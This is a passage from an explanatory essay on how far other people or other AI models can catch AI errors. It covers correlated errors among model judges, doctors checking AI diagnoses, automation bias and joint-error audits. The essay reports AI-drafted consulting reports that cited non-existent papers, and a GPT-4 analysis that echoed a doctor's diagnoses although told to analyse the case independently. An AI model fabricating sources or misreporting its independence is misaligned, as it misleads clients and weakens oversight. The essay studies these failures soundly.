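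Rudge took the errors to a national newspaper, which questioned the department. As Deloitte's client, the department could demand answers and money. The finance department also learned of the errors from the press, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). A colleague who spots a mistake in an office memo may have no similar way to make its author respond.

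The case only partly supports the claim that other people reveal AI errors. Deloitte had plenty of staff who could look at the work, and they missed the invented references. The academic who caught them was not involved in the project, and no one had asked him to check the report.

A second Deloitte report, which covered healthcare in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador and cost nearly C$1.6 million, met the same conditions for detection but had a different outcome. Fortune (2025) reported in November 2025 that it cited a paper by Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing researcher, and six other authors. Tomblin Murphy told the Independent, a local news outlet, that the paper "does not exist" and that she had worked with only three of the six. The report was public, she could hardly be mistaken about whether she had written the paper, and the Independent published her objection.

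Yet the report was still on the government's website when Fortune's article appeared, and no refund had been announced. A complaint to the province's professional body for accountants also failed. The body said in a May 2026 letter, quoted in Canadian Accountant, that it could not investigate because the province had signed its contract with Deloitte Inc., which is not a registered firm, rather than with Deloitte LLP. Press coverage exposed the error, but a remedy depended on a client or regulator with the power and the will to act.

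### The errors nobody found

Any error that an outsider exposes in this way has met all three conditions, so finding those conditions in two well-known cases doesn't show how often outsiders catch errors. If the press exposes five faulty reports in a year, the total could be five or five hundred. The undiscovered ones leave no record, and people go on treating them as sound.

The exposed errors are probably not typical either. It is easier to prove that a book doesn't exist than that a summary of a real book is slightly wrong, and a non-existent book makes a better headline. Reporters may also look harder at a firm that has already been caught, which could be one reason the second case also involved Deloitte.

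In October 2025 the finance department asked Deloitte how it knew that similar errors did not "remain undetected elsewhere", according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). It also wrote to every federal agency that had hired the firm in the past year to ask whether they had concerns. But agencies can report only the problems they have noticed. If the employment department had received the same letter in early August, it would probably have raised no concerns about its own Deloitte report.

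A better method would be to check every reference in a random sample of published reports, whether or not anything looks wrong. The resulting rate of faulty references could be compared with the number outsiders had already reported.

Even a full check misses some errors, but two checkers working separately can estimate how many. Suppose one finds 20 errors in a report, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second checker has found half of the errors on the first one's list. If she has also found half of all the errors in the report, there are 30 in total. The two lists together contain 25, so five remain undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the checkers' misses are independent. If both catch the obvious errors and overlook the same subtle ones, the true number is higher. The Australian officials' line-by-line check cannot give such an estimate, because they already had a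 list of the errors Rudge first reported.

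## Nine AI models judging the same questions

Few users have a reader like Christopher Rudge, but anyone can ask several AI models the same question. If the models made mistakes on different questions, comparing their answers would expose most of them without involving another person. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven developers, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek.

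Each question in the main dataset consisted of two sentences, and the models had to say whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. For example, "The shop is open at seven" contradicts "The shop closes at six". A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. The models answered 1,000 of these questions, 1,000 from a second dataset of the same kind, and 1,000 from a third in which they chose between two hypotheses.

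On the main dataset, the models were right 67.5% of the time on average. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, nearly the same as the best single model (71.8%).

### Why the vote helped so little

Nine judges who were each right 67.5% of the time and made independent errors would reach the right verdict on about 94% of such questions. Kohli got the same figure from a simulation that used each model's pattern of errors.

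A vote corrects a model's error only when enough of the other models get the question right. In Kohli's panel, the mean error correlation between two models was 0.39, so the models tended to get the same questions wrong. All nine were right on 290 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent judges with the same average accuracy would all be right on about 29. All nine were wrong on 51, though independent judges would almost never all be wrong. On these 341 questions, voting could not do better than any single model.

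Kohli's simulation accounted for some questions being harder than others, but this explained only 7% of the gap between 94% and 72%. The adjustment was rough because it sorted questions into just three groups by how much people disagreed about them, and questions that divide people aren't necessarily hard for models. With ten groups, it explained 13.5% of the gap.

An answer was more likely to be right when all nine models agreed on it. The models were unanimous on 319 questions and right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. When at least one model disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. But one unanimous answer in eleven was wrong, and almost none would have been if the models had judged independently. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions. On 22 of these, they split between the two wrong labels, so a user would at least have had some warning.

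### The effective number of opinions

The effective number of opinions is how many fully independent opinions a group of partly overlapping ones is worth. To derive it, score each judgement 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and average the scores of n judges on each question. Suppose every judge's score has the same variance V, and every pair of judges has the same error correlation r. The variance of the average is the sum of n variances and n(n−1) covariances, divided by n²:

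(nV + n(n−1)rV) / n² = (V/n) × (1 + (n−1)r)

For m independent judges the variance would be V/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective number = n / (1 + (n−1)r)

The n opinions count as n independent opinions if r is 0 and as one if r is 1. For Kohli's main dataset, the nine models count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 independent opinions.

As the number of models, n, grows, the effective number of independent opinions approaches 1/r, which is about 2.6 here. Any number of models of this kind would therefore be equivalent to fewer than three independent opinions. Five models already provide 1.96, and the other four add only 0.22.

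| | Main dataset | Second dataset | Third dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation between models | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective number, nine models | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Majority vote right | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Best single model right | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Majority vote right if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Effective number, ten human labels | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 |

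On the second and third datasets, the best model alone did better than the vote, because weaker models outvoted it. A user would need questions with known answers to identify the best model. Qwen3-32B did best on the main dataset, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on the second.

Kohli tried to improve the panel's results. Giving more weight to the more accurate models raised the score on the main dataset by 0.2 percentage points. Asking the models to reason step by step slightly raised the correlation between their errors, to 0.46, and slightly lowered the panel's accuracy, to 69.2%. Dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the vote by 1.3 points.

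Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, warn that the effective number does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. It also ignores how good the opinions are, so nine people who each answered by tossing a coin would have an effective number of nine.

### Models from different companies

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied over 350 models, mostly through their answers on two public leaderboards. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and four options per question, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked among the wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Random picking is a low baseline because almost everyone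 finds some wrong options tempting. Still, a user can't detect an error by comparing two models' answers if both models make the same one.

Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, but only by two to seven percentage points. Models from different companies can also make nearly identical mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Someone who consulted both would have received mostly the same answers.

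More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so better models may not solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues found an even higher correlation among models newer than those in Kohli's panel. They asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. The models were right 91–93% of the time, with a mean error correlation of 0.56, so the three together are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4 independent opinions. This does not seem to be simply because good models only get the hard questions wrong, since the correlation among leading models hardly changed when Hossain and colleagues allowed for how hard weaker models found each question. They did not identify the cause.

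Gorbett and colleagues tested whether it helps to choose a checker from a different model family. Fifteen models judged whether claims were true. For the family comparison, the researchers used two methods to derive verdicts from the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a claim, rather than from their written answers. They measured joint error as the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted. With the first method, choosing the second model from a different family lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the joint error only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second method, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while the joint error rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

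The joint error barely changed because the correlation accounts for only about half of it, and chance overlap for the rest. Some of the models from other families were also less accurate than average. With that difference in accuracy removed, changing families lowered the joint error by about one percentage point with the first method and not at all with the second. The joint error of individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair matters a great deal, but family is a poor guide to it.

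Three studies imply that asking one other model would still catch roughly two-fifths of the first model's errors. If two models have the same error rate p, the joint-error formula implies that the second shares p + r(1−p) of the first one's errors. With Kohli's averages, that is 0.325 + 0.391 × 0.675, or 59%, so the second model is right on the other 41%. The same calculation gives 40% for the three newer models that Hossain and colleagues tested. Gorbett and colleagues measured this directly and found that the second model exposed 39% or 43% of the more accurate model's errors, depending on the method.

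A weaker model may catch more of a leading model's errors but also dispute more of its correct answers. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small models that anyone can download, which were wrong about 34% of the time. If these averages held for a typical pair, the small model would be right on about 55% of the questions that a leading model with an 8% error rate got wrong. But on about 30% of all questions, it would contradict a correct answer from the leading model. The user would have to investigate about 35 disagreements per 100 questions to find four or five errors.

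Researchers can also detect some shared errors without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues gave models opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models each accept both claims, both have made a mistake. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the test revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in written answers. It cannot reveal the others, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because each model's answers are consistent.

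### Human labels on the same questions

Kohli's effective numbers for people are roughly twice those for the models. Kohli calculated them by drawing ten labels per question from the hundred that people had given and applying the same formula. Solving 10 / (1 + 9r) = 5.79 for r gives a human error correlation of about 0.08 on the main dataset, and the other two figures give 0.12 and 0.16. The models' correlations were between 0.33 and 0.39. Using nine labels, to match the nine models, would lower the effective numbers for people only slightly, to 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9.

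The comparison favours people, however, because the correct answer was whatever most of the same hundred people had chosen. If most of them make the same mistake, it is scored as correct, and all the models that avoid it are marked wrong together, which raises the correlation between models. This may have happened on some of the 51 questions that every model got wrong. Thirty-six of them came from the one-third of questions on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had chosen the same answer as the models.

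The models' errors remain correlated when the answers are less doubtful. On the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number for the nine models was only 2.67. On a separate test with fixed correct answers, it was 1.99. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, found possibly wrong answers for 5.5% of its questions. Removing those questions changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

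The human figures have no such support. The human correlation would probably be higher if it were measured against an answer key that did not come from the same people. Careless labels may also have kept it low, because different people's slips are unrelated. Forecasting offers a fairer comparison because events determine the correct answers. For forecasts, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a mean error correlation of 0.77 between models and cites 0.1–0.3 as typical between people.

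### People and models judging the same photographs

A user who shows an AI answer to a colleague needs someone whose errors differ from the AI's. Kohli did not measure whether people and AI models make different errors. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) did in *Can You Trust What You See?*, using the kind of photographs people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as pictures of spoiled food or a dented car. They collected 200 genuine photographs and had six image generators produce 1,200 imitations. Each of 136 people without forensic training judged 20 pictures, half of them genuine. Four AI models judged all 1,400.

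Across pictures, people's results correlated with the models' at 0.26–0.34, while the models' results correlated with one another at 0.66–0.84. The models were all strongly biased toward calling pictures genuine. None of them rejected a genuine photograph, but all four missed the same 38.8% of the fakes. If four independent detectors had the same average success rate, about 10% of the fakes would get past all four. People rejected 36% of the genuine photographs and accepted 35% of the fakes.

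Some of the difference comes from how people reasoned. One fake showed burnt toast served with fresh diced tomatoes. All four models confidently labeled it real, citing features such as natural lighting and texture. A participant judged it fake, reasoning that nobody would plate burnt food that way.

But the measured correlation between people and models, 0.26–0.34, is low partly because of noise. Each picture had only about 2.6 human judgements on average, so its human result depended heavily on who happened to see it. People as a group may therefore struggle with the same pictures as the models more than the correlation suggests, although a user who asks a single colleague also gets an answer that depends on whom they ask.

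On 18.8% of the pictures, people were right and most models were wrong, and on 15.2% both were wrong. People were therefore right on about 55% of the pictures that most models got wrong. That is more than the two-fifths that a second model typically gets right, but random guessing on a question with two answers would be right 50% of the time.

The models caught an average of 5.9% of the fakes from the best generator, while people caught 48.5%. But people also called 36% of genuine photographs fake, so they were only about 1.4 times as likely to object to one of these fakes as to a real picture. In Goldman's terms, their objection was weak evidence. The models rarely objected, but their objections were very strong evidence because they never flagged a genuine photograph. Lay people were fairly independent of the models but not skilled enough to be a good check on the hardest cases. The study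 did not test forensic experts, who might be both independent and skilled enough.

### When people make the same mistakes

People can share blind spots too, because they learn from the same textbooks and teachers. Software engineers faced this problem long before chatbots. To make critical systems safer, some had separate teams write their own versions of the same program and compared the outputs, expecting the teams to make different mistakes. The Airbus A310 used two such programs to control its wing flaps.

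Knight and Leveson tested that expectation in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million test cases.

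Of the 27 programs, six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. In one shared mistake, students tested whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of 0 degrees, forgetting that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Students at both universities made the same mistakes, so shared teachers cannot be the whole explanation. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

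Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. Among 48 programs, two or more failed together on 429 cases, compared with an expected 115. That is almost four times the expected number, compared with ten times for the students' programs. The ratio depends on the number of programs and how often each fails, so the lower ratio doesn't show that AI systems fail more independently than people.

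The pattern of failures suggests the opposite. In each experiment, 21 programs failed at least once. The students' failures overlapped, but each of their 21 programs failed a different number of times, so no two failed on exactly the same cases. Among the AI systems' 21 programs, 121 of the 210 possible pairs failed on exactly the same cases, and 87 of those pairs came from two different coding tools.

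Even so, voting in groups of three AI programs cut the average number of failed cases from 387 to 131. More than half of the failures came from one bad program, which the other two in a group could outvote. Groups whose members shared a fault still failed on as many as 419 cases. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that voting among five AI-written programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed.

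Knight and Leveson's result is a reason not to count several colleagues' agreement as several pieces of evidence. It matters less when one colleague checks an AI answer. Suppose two accountants learned the same outdated tax rule from the same manual. They are poor checks on each other where that rule applies, but either can catch an AI that invents a deduction. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, therefore treats independence as a property of the checker and the checked as a pair, so the same reviewer may be independent of one author but not of another.

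This reply works only to the extent that people and AI make different mistakes. Language models learn from what people write, so a model may have learned the outdated tax rule too. In the two programming experiments, the students and the AI systems both had trouble with geometry, including comparing angles. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and 46 language models were inconsistent in similar ways on everyday reasoning problems. But *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) found that people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models struggled to count objects and read text in pictures, which people found easy. How well a person can check an AI therefore depends on the kind of question, and a correlation measured on photographs may not hold for tax advice.

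A person's independence from an AI may also depend on when they see its answer. Ghanem argues that reviewers who read the AI's answer before forming a view are no longer independent of it, although this still needs a direct test. The people in the photograph study judged every picture without seeing the models' answers. A colleague who receives a question with the AI's answer attached may share more of the AI's errors than they did.

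## Doctors and AI models diagnosing the same cases

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, compared doctors' and AI models' answers on the same 2,133 written cases with known diagnoses. The cases came from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals practise on one another's cases, and included symptoms, medical history and test results. The person who submitted each case supplied the correct diagnosis, and licensed professionals checked it before anyone else attempted the case. Unlike in Kohli's study of nine models, the people whose accuracy was being measured did not supply the answer key.

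Physicians, more than half of them still in training, had contributed 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers then asked five language models for their five most probable diagnoses, in order. The models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Mistral Large, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Llama 2 70B, all from 2023 or early 2024 and much weaker than current ones. The doctors and the models answered without seeing each other's diagnoses.

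### Combining the answers

People and models often describe the same disease in different words, so the researchers first matched every diagnosis to an entry in a standard medical vocabulary. Each diagnosis then received points from every source that listed it: 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, multiplied by a weight for that source. The diagnosis with the most points came first on the group's list.

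Suppose a model lists pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, while a doctor lists the clot first and heart failure second. If their answers are weighted equally, pneumonia gets 1 point, heart failure gets 0.5, and the clot gets 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The group chooses the clot, although the model alone would have chosen pneumonia.

The researchers set the weights on one-fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. A source gained weight by getting a case right, and gained more if others in the group got it wrong. Each model had its own weight, but all doctors shared one because many had diagnosed only a few cases.

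Individual doctors left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 49% of cases, and the models left it off in 34% to 54%. This comparison somewhat favours the models, because they always had five guesses, while a doctor could stop at one. Still, four of the five models did better than the average doctor, and all five combined outperformed 85% of the doctors.

Adding a single doctor improved the results of every model. The gain was largest for the weakest model and smallest for the strongest. Adding one of the two best models to a group of doctors helped the group more than adding another doctor did.

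### Why mixed groups did best

Mixed groups benefit from complementarity, meaning that people and AI err on different questions, so combining them could be more accurate than either alone. When a model missed the correct diagnosis, an individual doctor listed it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model, and usually put it first. When a doctor missed it, the models listed it 31% to 51% of the time.

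By these figures, doctors' errors were only partly independent of the models' errors. The best model missed the diagnosis in 34% of cases and the average doctor in 49%, so both would have missed it in about 17% of cases if their errors were independent. Both missed it in about 24%, which implies an error correlation of about 0.3. The average doctor caught 30% of that model's misses, compared with the 51% expected if their errors were independent.

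A single doctor was therefore no better at catching errors than a second AI model, which caught roughly two-fifths of the first model's errors in the studies of other tasks. Doctors had the advantage of making different mistakes from the models. When two models both ranked a wrong diagnosis first, they chose the same one more often than a doctor and a model did. The vocabulary contains more than 83,000 disorders, so there are many possible wrong answers. When wrong answers differ, they split the points, and the correct diagnosis can rise to the top of the combined list.

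Groups of five doctors did much better than individual doctors. They missed the correct diagnosis in only 22% of cases and caught 55% to 65% of a model's misses, while the models caught only 17% to 32% of the groups' misses. This supports the idea of an expert network more strongly than the results for individual doctors do. However, the doctors in each group had answered separately, and colleagues who discuss a case might influence one another.

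Zöller and colleagues consider the improvement an upper limit on what hospitals could expect. The platform's editors may have chosen cases for their teaching value and left out many routine ones and some of the hardest. In addition, a computer combined the answers by a fixed rule, so no doctor had to decide whether to believe the AI.

### Doctors' answers before and after seeing the AI's

Since the strongest model gained least from a doctor's help, the benefit might disappear as models improve. The evidence on later models is mixed. In a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues, described in the trade report *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions*, pooled input from doctors improved how models ranked the possible diagnoses in complex cases. But *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, a 2026 meta-analysis by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, found that doctors working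 with AI did not consistently outperform AI alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, described in Medical Economics, reached a similar conclusion.

One possible reason is that a doctor who sees the AI's answer no longer gives a separate opinion. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) make this testable in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* by recording doctors' answers both before and after showing them the AI's. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered each question alone, then saw the answer from an AI assistant called CORA and could keep or change their own. CORA searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources. It ran on Llama 4 Scout, a 2025 model that anyone can download.

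The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The published counts can also be used to calculate how often the doctors and CORA were both wrong. CORA's answer was wrong in 92 of the 736 comparisons.

| | Before seeing CORA's answer | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong | 215 (29.2%) | 128 (17.4%) |
| Doctor and CORA both wrong | 44 (6.0%) | 61 (8.3%) |
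| Doctor right when CORA was wrong | 48 of 92 (52%) | 31 of 92 (34%) |
| Error correlation | 0.15 | 0.49 |

Seeing CORA's answer made the doctors more accurate but worse at catching its errors. Their accuracy rose to 82.6%, still below CORA's 87.5%, and they abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that could have exposed a mistake by CORA. CORA's answers were therefore the best choice for accuracy, but the answers the doctors wrote before seeing them were more useful for finding out when CORA was wrong.

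With a stronger model, doctors would have fewer errors to catch. A version of CORA running on GPT-5 was right on 93% of 2,207 similar questions. The study did not test whether doctors could catch as large a share of that version's errors.

When doctors thought that none of CORA's cited sources supported its wrong answer, they kept their own correct one in 23 of 25 cases, compared with only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one source did. They had some reason to trust the citations, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most of the doctors judging the question found a supporting source, and on 66% of the others. But the researchers did not assign convincing citations at random, so doctors may also have given way because they were less sure of their own answers.

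### Automation bias in trained and experienced doctors

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in doctors using software that supports medical decisions, according to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The review's clearest experimental estimate comes from a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

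Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience gave considerable protection against wrong suggestions, but even the experts rated more than half of those mammograms incorrectly.

Teaching doctors about AI might help as well. Qazi and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional medical resources. Half the doctors had access to unaltered recommendations. For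 the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The doctors with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. For the accuracy of the diagnosis they considered most likely, the scores were 76.1% and 90.5%, an adjusted difference of 18 percentage points. The two results are not independent, because the reasoning score depends heavily on the accuracy of the top diagnosis. According to a copy of the trial record published by Syfrah (2025), the top diagnosis is worth up to 18 points and each other item is worth at most one.

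Both averages include the three cases in which everyone received unaltered advice. If the planted errors did no harm in those cases, the loss in the other three was twice as large, about 28 to 37 points.

However, the trial had no group that worked without AI, so it did not measure how many doctors would have reached the right diagnosis alone. A doctor with no idea what was wrong would do well with correct advice and badly with flawed advice, without overriding their own knowledge. Some of the 14 to 18 points may come from a lack of good help rather than from automation bias. The mammogram figures have the same weakness, since they compare right suggestions with wrong ones. The study by Chanda and colleagues gives a cleaner estimate because the doctors had already committed to a correct answer, which they gave up in 17 of 48 cases (35%) when CORA's answer was wrong.

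The trial by Qazi and colleagues also cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. It shows only that bad advice could still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training.

Doctors can also trust AI too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a talk in which the Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar reported on a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them by one measure, yet access to it did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave its output too little weight. The same doctors can make both mistakes. The doctors using CORA kept their own wrong answer 36% of the time when CORA was right, about as often as they gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong.

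There is less evidence from real consultations. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers tested whether doctors with a chatbot's help wrote different clinical notes from doctors without it. They could not reliably tell the two sets of notes apart, which they took as strong evidence that the doctors had not simply adopted the chatbot's assessments. But if the chatbot mostly wrote what the doctors would have written anyway, copying it would barely change their notes. The comparison also does not show what the doctors would do when the chatbot was wrong.

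A warning about a particular answer may help more than general training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases. They could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each case, and three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. Some of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light rating based on the judgements of three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

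This result is evidence against the claim that other AI systems cannot check answers in a colleague's place. But the researchers had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so the other models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. They would probably be less useful for catching errors that ChatGPT makes by itself, since AI models share many of those.

### The order of asking

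Doctors can protect their first judgement by writing it down before they consult the AI. But Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) found in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* that if the AI receives the doctor's answer along with the case, that answer can influence the AI's own judgement.

Seventy American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its own diagnoses with the doctor's and comment on both. One group of 27 doctors began with the AI's analysis. The other 43 first answered alone, then pasted the case and their answers into the system, which was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's input.

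While running the sessions, a researcher noticed that these supposedly independent analyses seemed to follow the doctors' answers. The team then examined 58 AI analyses, half from each group. In the AI-first group, they compared the AI's diagnoses with those that doctors in the other group had given for the same case. All three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in 14 of 29 analyses (48%) when the AI had received them and in 1 of 29 (3%) when it had not.

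The gap is much too large to be chance, but it comes from only two of the six cases, and the team used another AI model, GPT-4o, to judge whether the diagnoses matched. The team had not planned the comparison. The gap also does not show that the AI dropped better ideas of its own, because the system listed five diagnoses and could repeat all three of the doctor's with room for two others. The title of *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) indicates that a doctor's input can push a model either way.

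Even if the doctor's diagnoses were good, their reappearance in the AI's list was poor evidence for them, because an AI that tends to repeat whatever diagnoses it receives is much like the guru's follower in Goldman's example. The doctor may still become more confident. Of the doctors who answered first, 97% said the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses.

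Putting the AI first has the opposite drawback. Everett and colleagues suspect that doctors find its conclusions more persuasive when they see them before forming a view, and they cite an earlier radiology study, *Who Goes First?* (2022), that found such an effect. Yet the order made little difference to overall scores. Doctors averaged 75% without AI, 82% when they answered before the AI and 85% when they answered after it, and the difference between the last two could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did about nine points better.

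That advantage is expected, because the AI alone averaged 87%. When an AI is more accurate than the doctor, following it closely tends to raise the doctor's score. The order that gives the best scores may therefore be the wrong one for catching the AI's errors, especially if those errors are rare.

A doctor can avoid both kinds of influence by writing down a diagnosis, giving the AI only the case description, and then comparing the two answers. The same method works outside medicine. Asking an assistant "I think this clause is invalid, do you agree?" gets a less independent opinion than asking only whether the clause is valid.

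### An audit of joint errors

In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) propose that hospitals measure how often their doctors and a model fail on the same cases before they adopt the model. Doctors would record their diagnosis and plan without AI, the model would receive the same information, and the hospital would score both against a reference answer. Each case then falls into one of four cells. In their worked example, which uses invented numbers, a hospital does this for 1,000 cases:

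| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right** | 845 | 60 |
| **Doctor wrong** | 80 | 15 |

The doctor is wrong and the model right on 8.0% of cases, the model is wrong and the doctor right on 6.0%, and both are wrong on 1.5%. In total, the doctor errs on 9.5% of cases and the model on 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71% of cases. The observed joint error rate is 2.1 times that.

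Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example, that a hospital reject a model if the joint error rate is more than 1.2 times the rate expected if the errors were independent, which here means above about 0.86%. Allowing for chance, the true rate in the example lies between 0.9% and 2.5%, so this model fails. They also recommend a stricter limit for cases where an error could cause serious harm.

However, this ratio can make a useful check look bad. In the example, the error correlation is only about 0.10, and the doctor is right on 60 of the 75 cases the model gets wrong, or 80%. Doctors who erred on 40% of cases, independently of the model, would pass the test but catch only 60% of its errors. A hospital therefore needs to look at the counts as well as the ratio. Amoei and colleagues ask hospitals to report the counts, and also require the model to be accurate enough.

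The test also needs a great many cases, because joint errors are rare and a small audit cannot distinguish independence from a moderate overlap. With the error rates in the example, a pair whose errors were independent would show about seven joint errors in 1,000 cases. The hospital could be confident that the true rate was below the limit only if it found no more than two. Amoei and colleagues calculate that such a pair would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

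### What to do when doctor and AI disagree

In the example, either the doctor or the model is right and the other wrong in 140 cases, so they disagree on at least that many. The hospital needs a rule for these disagreements. It makes 75 errors per 1,000 cases if it always follows the model and 95 if it always follows the doctor.

Amoei and colleagues would send each dispute to a second doctor who judges it independently. Disputed cases are probably harder than average, so this doctor might choose the wrong side in 30% of them. That would make 57 errors in total, 42 among the 140 disputes and 15 in the cases that the first doctor and the model both got wrong. This approach produces fewer errors than always following the model if the second doctor chooses wrongly in fewer than 60 of the disputes.

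Amoei and colleagues argue that a fixed rule of deferring to either side would also erode the independence that the hospital had measured. If doctors always had to defer to the model, for example, they would have little reason to work out their own diagnosis. The second doctor should probably not know which diagnosis came from the AI, since knowing could sway their choice.

Zöller and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement to save experts' time, in which a hospital asks another doctor only when the first is unsure or disagrees with a group of models. Both arrangements miss cases where the doctor and the AI confidently agree on a wrong diagnosis.

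Nobody has yet tested the audit in practice. Amoei and colleagues call their framework conceptual, and they know of no published four-cell count of unaided doctors' and a model's errors on a hospital's own cases. The CORA study provides similar counts, but for exam-style questions. The proposal also includes repeating the audit with doctors who can see the model's answers. The CORA study supports this step, because its error correlation more than tripled when doctors could see those answers.

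Hospitals can run the audit only on cases where they can eventually establish the correct diagnosis. They would also have to repeat it after every major model update, because an updated model can be more accurate on average but less useful alongside doctors if its remaining errors are in the cases that doctors also get wrong.

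## Stack Overflow and Metaculus after ChatGPT

Researchers asked the doctors in these studies to check AI answers, but strangers in an online community check each other's answers unasked, as Rudge did with Deloitte's report. Such a network can stop being a check if people leave it, or if they stay and repeat what an AI told them. Stack Overflow, a public question site for programmers, has lost nearly all its new questions since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On Metaculus, where people forecast events, the concern is that forecasters will consult the same few AI models and make the same mistakes.

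### How strangers correct an answer

Suppose a programmer asks on Stack Overflow how to remove repeated items from a list without changing the order of the rest. The first answer uses a command that removes the repeats but can scramble the order. Someone points this out in a comment, and someone else posts an answer that keeps the order. Readers vote the second answer up and the first down, so the better answer moves to the top. A year later, another user edits it to use a simpler method from a new version of the language.

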